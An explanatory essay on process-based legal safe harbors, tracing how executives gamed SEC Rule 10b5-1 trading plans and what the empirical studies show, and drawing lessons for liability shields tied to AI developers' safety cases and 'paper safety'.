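# How process-based safe harbors get gamed, and what that means for AI safety cases

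## What is a process-based safe harbor, and where do AI safety cases come in?

A process-based safe harbor is a legal protection that a person or company earns by following a stated procedure, whether or not harm follows. Lawmakers usually use one when courts and regulators cannot easily observe what they care about, and they tie the protection to a step that leaves a record. For example, a court cannot directly observe whether a company secret prompted an executive to sell shares, but it can check whether the executive signed a trading plan before the sale. Similarly, nobody can yet tell by inspection whether a powerful AI system is safe, but a court can check whether the developer ran certain tests and wrote up the results before release. Rule 10b5-1, the US defense for company insiders who schedule their stock trades in advance, has this structure, and so do several proposals to protect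 AI developers from lawsuits.

A process-based safe harbor is appealing because the company knows beforehand what it has to do, and the court can easily check whether the company did it. The weakness is that a company can sometimes complete the procedure without achieving what the procedure was meant to achieve. This is called gaming, which means meeting the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose.

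In Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025), the law professor Susan Morse describes a safe harbor as a rule that automatically treats someone as complying with the law once a particular set of facts holds. The rule can depend on a number. If the government tells lobbyists that it will not question up to $10 of food and drink for an official, they tend to spend $10. The rule can also depend on a procedure, which makes it a process-based safe harbor. For example, more than a million US employers a year use E-Verify to check new hires against a federal database. Running the check protects the employer from penalties even if the worker later turns out to have been ineligible.

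Morse (2025) points out in *The Truth About Safe Harbors* that safe harbors don't determine whether conduct outside them is legal. An employer who looks at a green card instead doesn't break the law by doing so, but lacks the safe harbor's guarantee.

The label "safe harbor" is a poor guide to where such rules exist. Davies (2026) observes in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors* that Congress almost never uses the phrase for a statutory provision, although judges and commentators use it thousands of times. Writers on AI also differ on what companies should have to do to get the protection. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for instance, describes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. Protection that requires companies to correct violations is harder to get without making real improvements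 than protection that requires only a document.

### How much a shield protects

For an AI developer, the main protection is against liability, meaning the duty to compensate people it has harmed. A shield is any rule that removes or reduces that liability in return for following a procedure. The amount of protection depends on the shield's legal form.

Immunity protects the developer most. It bars the claim, so a court never considers whether the developer was careful. An affirmative defense is weaker. As FindLaw defines it, such a defense does not deny the allegations but gives some other reason why the defendant is not liable, and the defendant bears the burden of proving it. The developer defeats the claim if it proves that it followed the procedure, and otherwise faces an ordinary lawsuit. A rebuttable presumption protects least. The court assumes some fact, such as that the developer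 took reasonable care, and the burden then shifts, in the words of Nolo's *presumption* entry, "to the opposing party to prove that the assumption is untrue". An injured person can still win with good enough evidence of carelessness.

The way a law is drafted can blur this order. If immunity comes with conditions, the developer may have to prove that it met them, which makes the immunity work much like an affirmative defense. US copyright law combines the two in this way for internet companies whose users infringe. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.29 Copyright—Affirmative Defense—Service Provider of Network Communications Services Defined* treats "safe harbor protection" as an affirmative defense, and a company qualifies partly by adopting a policy, reasonably implementing it and telling users about it. A presumption that only overwhelming evidence can rebut may in practice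 protect a developer nearly as well as immunity. Presumptions can also work against developers. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, suggests that courts could presume a developer liable when its AI agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice and somebody was hurt.

The value of a safe harbor also depends on the liability it replaces. Suppose a company blasts rock with dynamite and a stone goes through a neighbor's roof. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that US law treats blasting this way because it counts as abnormally dangerous. Under negligence, the company would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care, for example by firing the charge without covering it. Under a process-based safe harbor, the company would pay nothing if it had filed a blasting plan in the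 required form, even if the plan was poor, unless the rule also set a standard for the plan's quality.

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Whether AI models are also "products", subject to the partly stricter rules for defective goods, is an open question in most states. Under negligence law, a developer owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, not only to its customers, as Lawfare noted in 2024.

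Negligence may be closer to a procedural test than the blasting example suggests. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to be similarly narrow with AI and ask whether the company used well-established safety practices, rather than whether it was reasonable to build the system at all. Still, a plaintiff in a negligence case can argue that the usual practice was not good enough, which a strong shield would prevent.

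There is a serious reason to give developers some legal protection. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main basis of AI liability, also thinks the threat of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A company that looks hard for dangers produces evidence that can be used against it. Ramakrishnan therefore argues for regulation before release, with government or neutral experts checking the developer's work. Others argue for legal protection, so that developers can share their records without fear of being sued.

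### Safety cases and safety frameworks

Such a developer might produce a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It has a claim, an argument for the claim, evidence for the argument, and a description of the setting where they apply. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. Typically the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to whoever decides on release, such as a board or a regulator.

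Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a general-purpose AI model, purely as an illustration:

- **Claim:** the model does not pose unacceptable risk, which the sketch sets at a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.
- **Argument:** the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The sketch breaks this down into "red lines", such as particular dangerous abilities, and argues that the model crosses none of them.
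- **Evidence:** test results, the views of consulted experts, reports by outside testers who attacked the model, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to its abilities.
- **Context:** anyone with a free online account can use the model, while an AI monitor flags suspected misuse to staff. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and build tools around it. Once progress passes that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

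The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries took them up after accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s cast doubt on the older approach of following fixed design rules. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Critics have long complained that they give false assurance, and specialists use the term "paper safety" for bad ones that are bureaucratic exercises to rubber-stamp a decision already made. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) worry in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers are drifting that way. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design and follows the system until it is retired. They object that much of the writing on AI safety cases concentrates on the moment of release, when the only question left is whether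 tests found anything alarming.

A safety framework, which companies and lawmakers often mention together with safety cases, is a developer's published statement of which risks it tests for, which thresholds it uses and what it does when a model crosses one. It covers all of a company's most advanced models, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. Following a framework does not amount to a safety case, because the framework's thresholds could be far too high. Buhl and colleagues therefore require the safety case to justify the framework as well, by explaining why a system below the thresholds is safe enough to release.

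Safety cases fit awkwardly with process-based safe harbors. A safety case is supposed to show that the system is safe enough, which Buhl and colleagues expressly distinguish from showing that the developer used the latest testing techniques. But if a statute protects any developer that has prepared a safety case, the judge only has to check that the document exists and contains the required parts. Protection then doesn't depend on whether the system is safe enough, unless the statute also requires the judge, or some competent reviewer, to decide whether the argument is sound.

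Without such a statute, each document is only evidence, and it can help either side. A developer may cite its safety case to show that it took reasonable care, while a plaintiff may cite the same document to show that the company knew of the danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that courts already use voluntary standards when they judge negligence. A company that commits to such standards and then ignores them takes a legal risk. The paper also recommends a federal certification program that would cap liability for compliant companies, and it lists safety cases for each major release among the records that could help developers gain protection. Some bills would give safety documents protection by statute.

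NTIA, the US federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, took no position on safe harbors for AI companies in its early review, *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), and left the question for thorough study. The review did state that audits and similar checks do not replace appropriate liability rules. It also quoted one commenter, The Future Society, warning about "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability.

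### When a shield keeps the incentive to be safe

Whether a shield makes developers careless depends partly on the numbers. Suppose a system has a 3% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and $10 million of safety work would cut that chance to 1%. The work would reduce expected harm by $20 million, from $30 million to $10 million, so from society's point of view it is worth the cost.

The developer compares the cost with its own expected payment, which is the chance of harm, times the chance that the shield fails, times $1 billion. The shield fails if a court finds that the developer did not qualify or if the plaintiff overcomes the presumption.

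| Rule | Expected payment without the work | Expected payment with the work | Saving | Does $10 million of work pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no shield | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Shield fails 10% of the time, whatever the developer does | $3 million | $1 million | $2 million | No |
| Shield fails 80% of the time without the work, 10% with it | $24 million | $1 million | $23 million | Yes |

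Under full liability, the developer saves exactly what society saves by doing the work, so it does the work. A shield that holds nine times out of ten regardless of safety reduces the developer's saving to $2 million, and a developer that cares only about money skips the work. With the shield in the last row, a careful developer still has only a 10% chance of losing protection, but a careless one will probably lose it, which restores the reason to be careful.

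In practice, a shield preserves the incentive only if the chance of losing it rises as real safety falls. A flat failure rate would also work if it were high enough, but in this example it would have to reach 50%, and few companies would go to much trouble for a protection that fails half the time. The link to safety can be imperfect. If careful developers lose the shield 10% of the time, careless ones have to lose it about 37% of the time before the work pays for itself. An ideal negligence rule has this property, because a court that could see everything would hold a developer liable for skipping $10 million of work that averts $20 million of expected harm, and would let off one that had done the work.

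Most of the $23 million saving in the last row comes from keeping the shield, and very little from having fewer accidents. If a developer leaves the chance of harm at 3% but produces documents good enough to cut the shield's failure rate from 80% to 10%, its expected payment falls from $24 million to $3 million, a saving of $21 million. If the documents cost $1 million, the developer comes out $20 million ahead, compared with $13 million for doing the actual safety work. So the shield in the last row works only while courts can tell safety work from documents that only describe it well.

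These calculations assume that the developer has $1 billion to pay and that victims can trace the harm and sue. If either assumption is false, liability is too weak even without a shield. The calculations also leave out reputation, which gives a company some reason to avoid disasters regardless of the law.

Economists know the underlying problem from the study of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer whose worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer can measure that effort only imperfectly, and much better for some tasks than for others. If the tasks compete for the same limited attention, a bigger reward for the measurable task draws effort away from the rest. The harder the neglected tasks are to measure, the weaker that reward should be, and in some cases the best contract is a flat wage with no bonus. Their example is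 paying teachers by test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

Here the lawmaker is like the employer and the developer is like the worker. A lawmaker can easily check a safety document but not the safety of the system, so a large reward for the document could lead the developer to move money and staff away from making the system safer. This assumes that the two tasks compete for resources. Advocates of safety cases at least partly disagree. They believe that writing out an explicit argument helps a developer find holes in its own assessment, so rewarding the document would also improve safety somewhat. Both effects are probably real, and their balance will depend on how demanding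 the reviewer is. Weil is pessimistic about fixed requirements in general because companies have a reason to meet them but little reason to go beyond them.

Organizations do change their behavior to fit the terms of a safe harbor, sometimes substantially. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that their special-education policies would not be flagged in audits if special-education students made up no more than 8.5% of enrollment, a numerical test rather than a procedural one. Over the following decade, the statewide share of students in special education fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, according to Texas Law's account of Morse's research. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017, after a federal letter of reprimand.

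## How did the trading-plan defense work, and where were its gaps?

US law forbids executives, directors and other company insiders from trading their company's shares on the basis of inside information, meaning nonpublic facts that would matter to an investor. The ban rests on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a general anti-fraud provision, and on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under it. Congress has never defined insider trading, so courts have worked out the details case by case.

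The ban also creates a problem for honest executives. Companies often pay them partly in shares, and they eventually want to sell some to raise cash or diversify their savings. But they almost always know something about the company that investors do not, as Rosenfeld explains in *Insider Abstention and Rule 10b5-1 Plans* (2024). Before 2000, insiders accused of illegal trading often argued that they had the information but had not used it, because they were selling for an unrelated reason.

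Courts disagreed about whether insiders were liable for trading while they possessed inside information, or only if they used it. In 1993 the federal appeals court in New York suggested that knowingly possessing the information was enough. In 1998 the appeals court in Atlanta held that the insider must have used the information, although possession was strong evidence of use. The same year, the appeals court in San Francisco ruled that prosecutors in a criminal case had to prove use.

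In its December 1999 proposal, the SEC favored something close to the possession test. It doubted that anyone could ignore inside information when deciding to trade, and quoted the New York court's remark that "material information can not lay idle in the human brain". But it accepted that a strict possession test would be unfair to someone who decided to sell in January, learned inside information in February and completed the sale in March.

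Rule 10b5-1, which the SEC adopted in August 2000, was a compromise. It treated any trade by someone aware of inside information as a trade "on the basis of" that information, whatever the motive. In return, it gave insiders an affirmative defense for trades they had arranged before they learned the information. In its fact sheet on the proposal, the SEC reasoned that if a trade followed from an earlier plan made in good faith, "it will be clear that the person did not use ...".

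There was also a legal reason for the defense. Section 10(b) covers only fraud, which requires a guilty mind. The Mercatus Center's *Some Challenges for Congress's Proposed Reform of Insider Trading Plans* argues that an awareness test without exceptions would have punished people who could prove their trades were innocent, and so might have exceeded the SEC's powers. Some commenters wanted to let any defendant escape liability by showing that the information played no part in the trade. The SEC refused because this would have undone the certainty it was trying to create. An insider with an innocent motive but no prior arrangement therefore had no defense under the rule.

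### The original conditions

Under the text that the SEC published in 2000, an insider who had traded while aware of inside information had to satisfy four conditions:

1. Before learning the information, the insider had signed a binding contract to trade, instructed someone else to trade, or adopted a written trading plan.
2. The arrangement fixed the amount, price and date of the trades, or contained a written formula or computer program for working them out. Alternatively, the insider could hand these decisions to someone else, provided that the insider kept no influence over them and the other person did not know the information either.
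3. The trade followed the arrangement. The insider had not changed the amount, price or timing, and had not entered into or altered an offsetting trade (a hedge).
4. The insider had made the arrangement in good faith and not as part of a scheme to evade the ban.

The SEC gave the example of an employee with a child in college. While she had no inside information, she wrote a plan to exercise stock options and sell the shares one month before each tuition bill, with the number of shares tied to the size of the bill. She could let those sales go ahead even if she later learned that the company was in trouble. She could also change the plan in good faith, but only while she had no inside information, and the changed plan counted as a new one.

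The final rule was looser than the proposal. The SEC had originally described written plans as meant for an insider with a "regular, pre-established program" of trading, and would have protected only a plan that the insider had "previously adhered to", but it dropped that requirement. After commenters complained that the defense was too rigid, it also allowed plans to set a limit price, such as "sell only at $60 or more". It had asked whether a lawyer should have to approve each plan, but decided against this after hearing about the cost. According to the SEC's *Manual of Publicly Available Telephone Interpretations* (2001), a collection of staff guidance, a trading plan had to be in writing but a contract or an instruction to a broker did not.

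The SEC did not require a waiting period between adopting a plan and trading under it, or a minimum number of trades. It also did not limit the number of plans or require people to publish them. The defense became popular, perhaps because it had so few requirements. Rosenfeld cites an SEC count of almost 6,000 people at about 1,700 companies who reported trades under such plans in 2021, and the SEC thought the true number was probably much higher.

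### Signing a plan while holding a secret

The simplest abuse was to learn bad news, sign a plan and sell before the news came out. This broke the rule, because the insider already knew the information when signing. In 2007, after academic studies had made the SEC suspicious, its enforcement director, Linda Thomsen, said that a plan would not protect executives who were in fact trading on inside information (Hamilton, 2007, *SEC Examining Possible Abuse in Rule 10b5-1 Plans*).

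Abuse of the plans was hard to prove. In court, insiders had to show that they had adopted their plans before learning the inside information. But a case reached court only if somebody noticed the trade, suspected the plan and found evidence of what the executive knew on the day of signing. The SEC did bring some cases. It accused Ken Lay of Enron and Angelo Mozilo of Countrywide Financial of insider trading that involved manipulated plans. In 2022 it settled with two executives of Cheetah Mobile, a Chinese technology company, after finding that they knew of bad news when they adopted their plans. Prosecutors later convicted another executive, Terren Peizer, for trading under plans adopted in similar circumstances. These are few cases for a defense that thousands of people use, though the number of prosecutions is weak evidence of how common the abuse was.

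The defense was easier to abuse because it required no waiting period between adopting a plan and trading. An insider who knows bad news needs to sell before the company announces it. *Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) examined 20,595 plans under which executives sold shares between January 2016 and May 2020. About 14% of the plans began trading within 30 days of adoption, and 1% began on the same day. Larcker and colleagues question whether a same-day trade can be considered planned in advance.

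A quick sale under a trading plan can be legitimate. The Mercatus Center gives the example of a chief financial officer whose company has just closed its trading window for three weeks, and who suddenly needs cash within four weeks. The officer has no inside information now but may have some by then. A plan that sells in four weeks is a proper use of the defense, and a long mandatory wait would make the defense useless to this officer. But the original rule treated this officer the same as a dishonest one with an identical plan, unless someone could establish what each of them knew.

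The rule's wording also allowed plans with only one trade, which made up 49% of the plans that Larcker and colleagues studied. Such a plan is economically the same as an ordinary order to a broker to sell on a certain date or at a certain price. The requirement that the SEC dropped would apparently have excluded these plans, since an insider cannot have adhered to a plan before its first trade.

The number of trades matters because inside information helps only with sales made before it becomes public. Suppose an executive owns 120,000 shares worth $50 each and knows that an announcement in six weeks will cut the price to $30. If the plan sells everything in one trade next month, the executive avoids a loss of $2.4 million. If it sells 10,000 shares a month for a year, starting next month, only one sale comes before the announcement, and the executive avoids a loss of $200,000. So a long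 series of equal sales works poorly for insider trading, even for a dishonest executive.

Executives regularly had inside information about quarterly earnings. Suppose a quarter ends on March 31 and the company announces its results on April 25. By late March, senior executives have a good idea of the results. Many companies ban insiders from trading in the weeks around the end of the quarter for this reason, but an executive could sign a plan on March 20 to sell shares on April 10. Larcker and colleagues found that 38% of plans sold shares before the company announced earnings for the quarter in which they were adopted. They argue that some executives were using plans to get around their own companies' trading bans. The 38% also includes plans signed early in a quarter, when executives would know much less about the results.

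Whether a March 20 plan broke the rule depended on how much the executive knew and whether that information would have mattered to an investor. An executive who had seen a draft of disappointing results clearly broke the rule, but one who had only a vague sense that sales were slow might not have. The two plans would look the same to an outsider.

Insiders could also use secret information more subtly, through a plan's price limits and formulas. Mavruk and Seyhun (2016), in *Do SEC's 10b5-1 Safe Harbor Rules Need to Be Rewritten?*, give several examples for a share that trades at $100. One plan sells nothing until the price passes $125 and then sells rapidly. It would suit an insider who knows the price is unlikely to fall but thinks anything above $125 would be too high. Another plan buys 20,000 shares a month at $100 or less, buys fewer as the price rises, and stops at $125. It would suit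 an insider who knows of good news that would raise the share's value by up to 25%. By contrast, Mavruk and Seyhun think a plan for raising cash should sell the same amount at regular intervals, whatever the price.

The SEC allowed limits and formulas, so the plans in these examples looked proper. They broke the rule only if the insider had used inside information to choose the numbers. That would be hard to show, because an executive who just doesn't want to sell at a low price could reasonably write the $125 plan too.

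### Cancelling a plan

An insider could also sign a plan honestly, learn inside information later, and profit by canceling the plan. SEC staff confirmed in May 2001 that canceling while aware of inside information did not violate Rule 10b-5. The rule applies only "in connection with the purchase or sale" of a security. The Supreme Court had held in 1975 that this requires an actual purchase or sale, and canceling a planned sale is not one.

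To see what this was worth, suppose a share trades at $50 and is equally likely to go to $70 or $30 when the company announces news. An insider has a plan to sell 100,000 shares before the announcement and will learn the news shortly before the sale.

| What the insider does | Price if the news is good | Price if the news is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the plan sell, whatever the news | $50 | $50 | $50 |
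| Has no plan and sells after the announcement | $70 | $30 | $50 |
| Cancels if the news is good and sells after the announcement, otherwise lets the plan sell | $70 | $50 | $60 |

The right to cancel is worth an average of $10 a share, or $1 million on 100,000 shares, and other investors bear the cost. If the insider always goes through with the sale, buyers pay $50 for shares that are worth $50 on average. If the insider cancels whenever the news is good, buyers get only shares that are about to fall to $30. The right is worth more when the secret news could move the price further. If the price could move only to $55 or $45, the right would be worth $250,000.

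In effect, the insider had a free put option, which is a right, but not an obligation, to sell at a fixed price. The same 2001 guidance treated actual put options more strictly. An insider who bought one and exercised it while aware of inside information had no defense, because exercising the option was a separate investment decision. A plan that the insider could cancel at will had the same payoff, but letting it run did not count as a new decision to sell.

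The staff did put some limits on canceling. Canceling even one trade ended the whole plan, so later trades needed a new plan to qualify for the defense. Canceling could also cast doubt on whether the insider had adopted the plan in good faith, and without good faith, earlier sales under the plan lost their protection. The SEC itself repeated these points in *Calculation of Average Weekly Trading Volume Under Rule 144* (2001) and added that canceling in the weeks after the September 11 attacks would not by itself suggest bad faith.

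Neither limit would have affected the insider in the example. The insider had made no earlier sales under the plan that could lose their protection. Once the good news was announced, the insider could sell without any defense, unless they had since learned other inside information. The limits were a greater threat to someone who kept canceling plans and adopting new ones. The marked-up text in Gibson Dunn's *April 2025 10b5-1 C&DI Updates* (2025) shows that by 2009 the staff had added that the time between canceling one plan and adopting the next was relevant to good faith.

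Rosenfeld considers canceling a plan to avoid a loss the same in substance as insider trading. The law can generally do little about insiders who use a secret to decide *not* to trade, because nobody can tell what they would otherwise have done. A trading plan removes that difficulty because it records the intended trade in writing. Rosenfeld therefore suggests that prosecutors try other laws, such as the mail and wire fraud statutes, which do not require a purchase or sale "in connection with" the fraud. But insiders who canceled had so far escaped liability under Rule 10b-5.

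Insiders can have innocent reasons to cancel a plan, such as a change in family finances, and the Mercatus Center warns that a ban on canceling would push them toward plans that bind them for less time. It also believes that the SEC foresaw strategic canceling when it wrote the rule, and may have accepted it in exchange for the broader definition of insider trading.

### Overlapping plans and the timing of news

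Insiders who wanted more choice could adopt several plans at once. An executive who intended to sell 50,000 shares in each of the next four quarters could put each sale in a separate plan, then cancel the second plan and keep the rest. If all four sales were in one plan, canceling the second would end the plan and leave the other sales without a defense. The SEC had not limited the number of plans, though a court might still have seen the arrangement as a scheme to evade the ban.

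The Mercatus Center considers a limit on overlapping plans largely unnecessary because the rule already prohibited hedging, and because an insider whose circumstances change may need a second plan. The hedging ban blocked one trick the SEC had foreseen, in which an insider sets up offsetting trades and then cancels whichever side turns out badly. But it probably did not stop an insider from holding several plans that all sold shares. SEC staff had advised that a person with a plan to sell 10,000 shares a month could sell another 15,000 outside it without losing the defense for the planned sales, because the extra sale was not a hedge. The defense did not cover the extra sale itself.

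Executives who influenced company announcements could also leave their plans unchanged and time the news around the trades. Suppose a chief executive's plan will sell 100,000 shares on June 15, and the company has just won a contract that will raise the share price by $3. Announcing the contract on June 10 instead of June 20 earns the chief executive an extra $300,000. Delaying bad news until after June 15 works the same way. Insiders had to give up influence over "how, when, or whether" the trades took place, but not over the share price on the day.

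The good-faith condition did not help much here either, because it originally covered only how the insider entered into the plan. A chief executive who signed honestly in January and timed an announcement in June had arguably met it. SEC guidance has since widened the condition to include whether the person "has acted in good faith with respect to the plan" (*Question 120.18*, 2025). Under the old rule, the law was less clear on timing announcements than on canceling, and in 2016 CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Legality of Opportunistically Timing Public Company Disclosures* was still examining whether such timing was illegal. A false or misleading announcement could be fraud in its own right, but an executive could often gain just by choosing when to publish a true one.

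### What outsiders could see

Most of these maneuvers were hard to detect because neither the insider nor the company had to publish a plan, or to announce that the insider had changed or canceled it. Mavruk and Seyhun point out that regulators therefore could not check whether insiders were following their plans. Some companies announced plans voluntarily. In 2007, according to the Los Angeles Daily Journal's *Rule 10b5-1 Trading Plans Face Increased Regulatory Scrutiny* (2007), Thomsen's division was looking into whether companies disclosed that executives had adopted plans but not that they had later changed or ended them. Investors in such a company would believe that an executive's sales were on a fixed schedule when they no longer were.

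Insiders had to report each trade on a Form 4 within two business days, but they did not have to say whether they had made it under a plan. Those selling restricted shares (shares with legal limits on resale) also filed a Form 144, a notice of the intended sale, which was supposed to include the date they adopted any plan. With that date, an investigator could at least see how soon after adopting the plan the insider started selling.

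Few people ever saw the date, because the SEC accepted Form 144 by mail and did not put paper filings in its online database. Larcker and colleagues report that 99% of the filings from 2016 to 2019, more than 90,000 of them, were on paper. The SEC kept these in a reading room and destroyed them after 90 days, so an investor who became suspicious when bad news came out four months after a sale could no longer check the form.

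The SEC proposed more disclosure in 2002 but never adopted the proposal. The Mercatus Center defends the lack of disclosure, arguing that a lawful plan contains no inside information, so investors would learn nothing about the company's prospects from reading it. That is true if the only purpose is to inform investors, but disclosure would also have let outsiders compare each trade with the plan and count how often insiders canceled. Without it, commercial data vendors had the best records of adoption dates. They sent couriers to the reading room to scan the forms before the SEC destroyed them.

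## How strong is the evidence that insiders gamed the defense?

Because insiders did not have to publish their plans, researchers could rarely tell whether an insider had signed one while aware of bad news. Instead, they looked at what happened to share prices after insiders sold. If insiders use plans only to raise cash or diversify, their companies' shares should do about as well after the sales as comparable shares. If the shares regularly do worse, some of the insiders probably knew bad news was coming.

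### Inferring gaming from share prices

The usual measure is the abnormal return, which is a share's return minus the return on a benchmark, such as its industry, over the same period. Suppose an executive sells $1 million of shares, and over the next six months the share price falls 10% while the industry falls 4%. The abnormal return is −6%, and by selling, the executive has avoided a loss $60,000 larger than the industry's decline would have caused. One such sale is weak evidence, since many uninformed sales also come before a bad period by chance. But luck should roughly cancel out over thousands of sales, so an average well below zero needs another explanation.

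Share prices may fall after executives sell for reasons other than inside information. Executives tend to sell after the price has risen, and a share that has risen unusually fast may fall back by itself. Investors who see that a chief executive has sold may sell too, which pushes the price down. Price limits in trading plans can also lead a researcher to find a negative average return by accident.

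Suppose a plan sells one block of shares a month for up to two months, but only at $100 or more. The share price starts at $100 and rises or falls by $4 each month with equal probability, so nobody can predict which way it will move. After the first sale, the plan sells again if the price rises and stops if it falls.

| Price after the first sale | Probability | Change after each sale | Average for the plan |
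|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 50% | −$4 | −$4 |
| Rises, then falls | 25% | +$4, −$4 | $0 |
| Rises twice | 25% | +$4, +$4 | +$4 |

A researcher who averages the price changes within each plan, and then averages across plans, will find that the price falls by $1 after a sale, even though the executive knew nothing. Counting every sale equally gives the correct answer of zero. Mavruk and Seyhun report that Rik Sen raised this kind of problem in a 2008 working paper, arguing that common methods give too much weight to planned sales that come before a price fall. Sen found no significant abnormal returns after planned sales made between January 2003 and June 2006.

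### The early studies

*SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (Jagolinzer, 2009) was the first large study. It used plans that companies or insiders had chosen to disclose in SEC filings and press releases between October 2000 and December 2005. Planned sales tended to come after good company performance and before bad performance, and they earned larger abnormal returns than sales by colleagues who did not use plans. Jagolinzer checked whether investors' reactions to the reported trades or an ordinary reversal after a price rise could explain these results, and concluded that they probably did not.

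The best-known numbers come from a draft that Jagolinzer circulated in December 2006. According to Mondaq's *Rule 10b5-1 Plans Under Scrutiny*, the draft covered more than 100,000 trades by over 3,000 executives at almost 1,250 companies. Trades under plans beat the market by more than 6% over six months, compared with 1.9% for trades made without plans by executives at the same companies. That gap is very large, but Sen's objection is a reason not to rely on its exact size.

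Voluntary disclosure also weakened the evidence, because the companies that revealed plans may not have been typical. In a study published in full in 2015, Henderson, Jagolinzer and Muller found that companies were more likely to disclose a plan if they faced a higher risk of lawsuits and if their insiders had more opportunity to trade strategically. In their summary, *Voluntary Disclosures Regarding Insiders’ Rule 10b5-1 Trading Plans*, they argue that insiders gained a strategic advantage by "hiding in plain sight", because announcing a plan strengthened their legal defense in advance and let them trade more profitably at less risk.

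This suggests that voluntary disclosure can make gaming easier, at least when a company can announce a plan and keep quiet about canceling it. It is less clear how much of the higher return the disclosure caused. If companies with the best-informed insiders were also the most likely to disclose, their insiders would have earned more even without disclosure. For the same reason, Jagolinzer's sample may have overstated how profitable the average plan was.

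Mavruk and Seyhun used a much broader sample of 1.53 million open-market trades by insiders from 2003 to 2013, including about 268,000 sales that insiders had labeled as planned. To avoid counting overlapping sales as independent evidence, they constructed a hypothetical portfolio that each day held every share insiders had sold in the previous month. They compared its daily return with the return predicted from the market and other standard influences on share prices, then repeated the comparison for longer periods.

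In the month after a planned sale, the shares underperformed predictions by about 0.06% a day, or roughly 1.2% over the month. After other sales, the shortfall was 0.05% a day, and the difference was not statistically significant. Over a full year, the shortfall was about 7.5% for both kinds of sale. Mavruk and Seyhun concluded that planned trades did not merit special legal protection.

Their evidence on how insiders gamed the defense is weaker. They argued that a profitable first trade shows the insider already had inside information when setting up the plan. But they defined the first trade as the insider's first in the whole dataset, which may not be the first under a particular plan. Later planned sales also did about as well as first ones.

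They also found that irregular planned sales were profitable over every period they tested, while regular monthly sales of the same number of shares were significantly profitable only over the first month. They took this as a sign that insiders were changing or canceling their plans. But the estimated returns for the two groups were almost identical over one month, six months and a year. The estimates for regular sales were just less precise over the longer periods, so this is weak evidence that irregular sales did better.

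### Plans that started trading quickly

To test whether insiders were signing plans with bad news in mind, researchers needed to know when each plan began. Larcker and colleagues bought those dates from a company that scanned the paper forms. Their data covered 20,595 plans, through which 10,123 executives at 2,140 companies sold $105.3 billion of shares in 55,287 trades.

For each plan, they measured how the company's stock performed against its industry over the 120 trading days (about six months) after the first sale. Counting one sale per plan also avoids the averaging problem described above. If executives were exploiting inside information, the worst returns should follow plans whose first sale came soon after adoption, before the news came out.

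| Days from adoption to first sale | All plans | Plans with one trade | Plans with several trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | −2.5% | −3.7% | −1.2% |
| 31–60 | −1.5% | −4.4% | +1.1% |
| 61–90 | +1.3% | −1.4% | +3.1% |
| 91–120 | +0.1% | −2.4% | +2.3% |
| 121–150 | +1.2% | −3.2% | +3.8% |
| 151–180 | +0.6% | −0.5% | +1.2% |
| 181 or more | +0.3% | −1.4% | +3.0% |

The figures for all plans fit this prediction. Shares fell 2.5% relative to their industry when the first sale came within 30 days, and 1.5% when it came after 31 to 60 days. The effect disappeared for later first sales. Executives who started within 30 days also sold more, with a median first sale of $573,000, compared with $360,000 for those who waited more than six months.

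The effect persisted among plans with only one trade, which made up about half the sample. Shares traded under these plans did worse than the industry at every delay, even when the executive had waited more than six months. If these executives were using inside information, some were using information that took a long time to come out, and a waiting period of two or three months would not have stopped them.

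At least part of this has a less suspicious explanation. Larcker and colleagues counted the trades that executives made under each plan, which may be fewer than the plan allowed. Suppose a plan would sell once a month at $100 or more. If the price drops to $90 after the first sale and stays there, the plan stops selling and counts as a single-trade plan. If the price rises, the plan keeps selling and counts as a plan with several trades. This alone would make returns look bad after single trades and good after the first of several, at every delay, as they do in the table. The results for all plans are better evidence because they don't have this problem.

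Larcker and colleagues also looked at plans that executives adopted and began using before the company announced that quarter's earnings. Shares fell by 2% to 3% relative to their industry over the six months after these sales, but there was no consistent fall when the first sale came after the announcement. This pattern is what we would expect if executives knew the quarter's results when they signed. It isn't entirely separate evidence, though, because plans that start trading before the next earnings announcement have usually also started soon after adoption.

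The study includes no tests of statistical significance, although the results were similar without the industry adjustment and over periods as short as 10 days. It covers only sales that required a Form 144, so its results may not apply to insiders' other sales.

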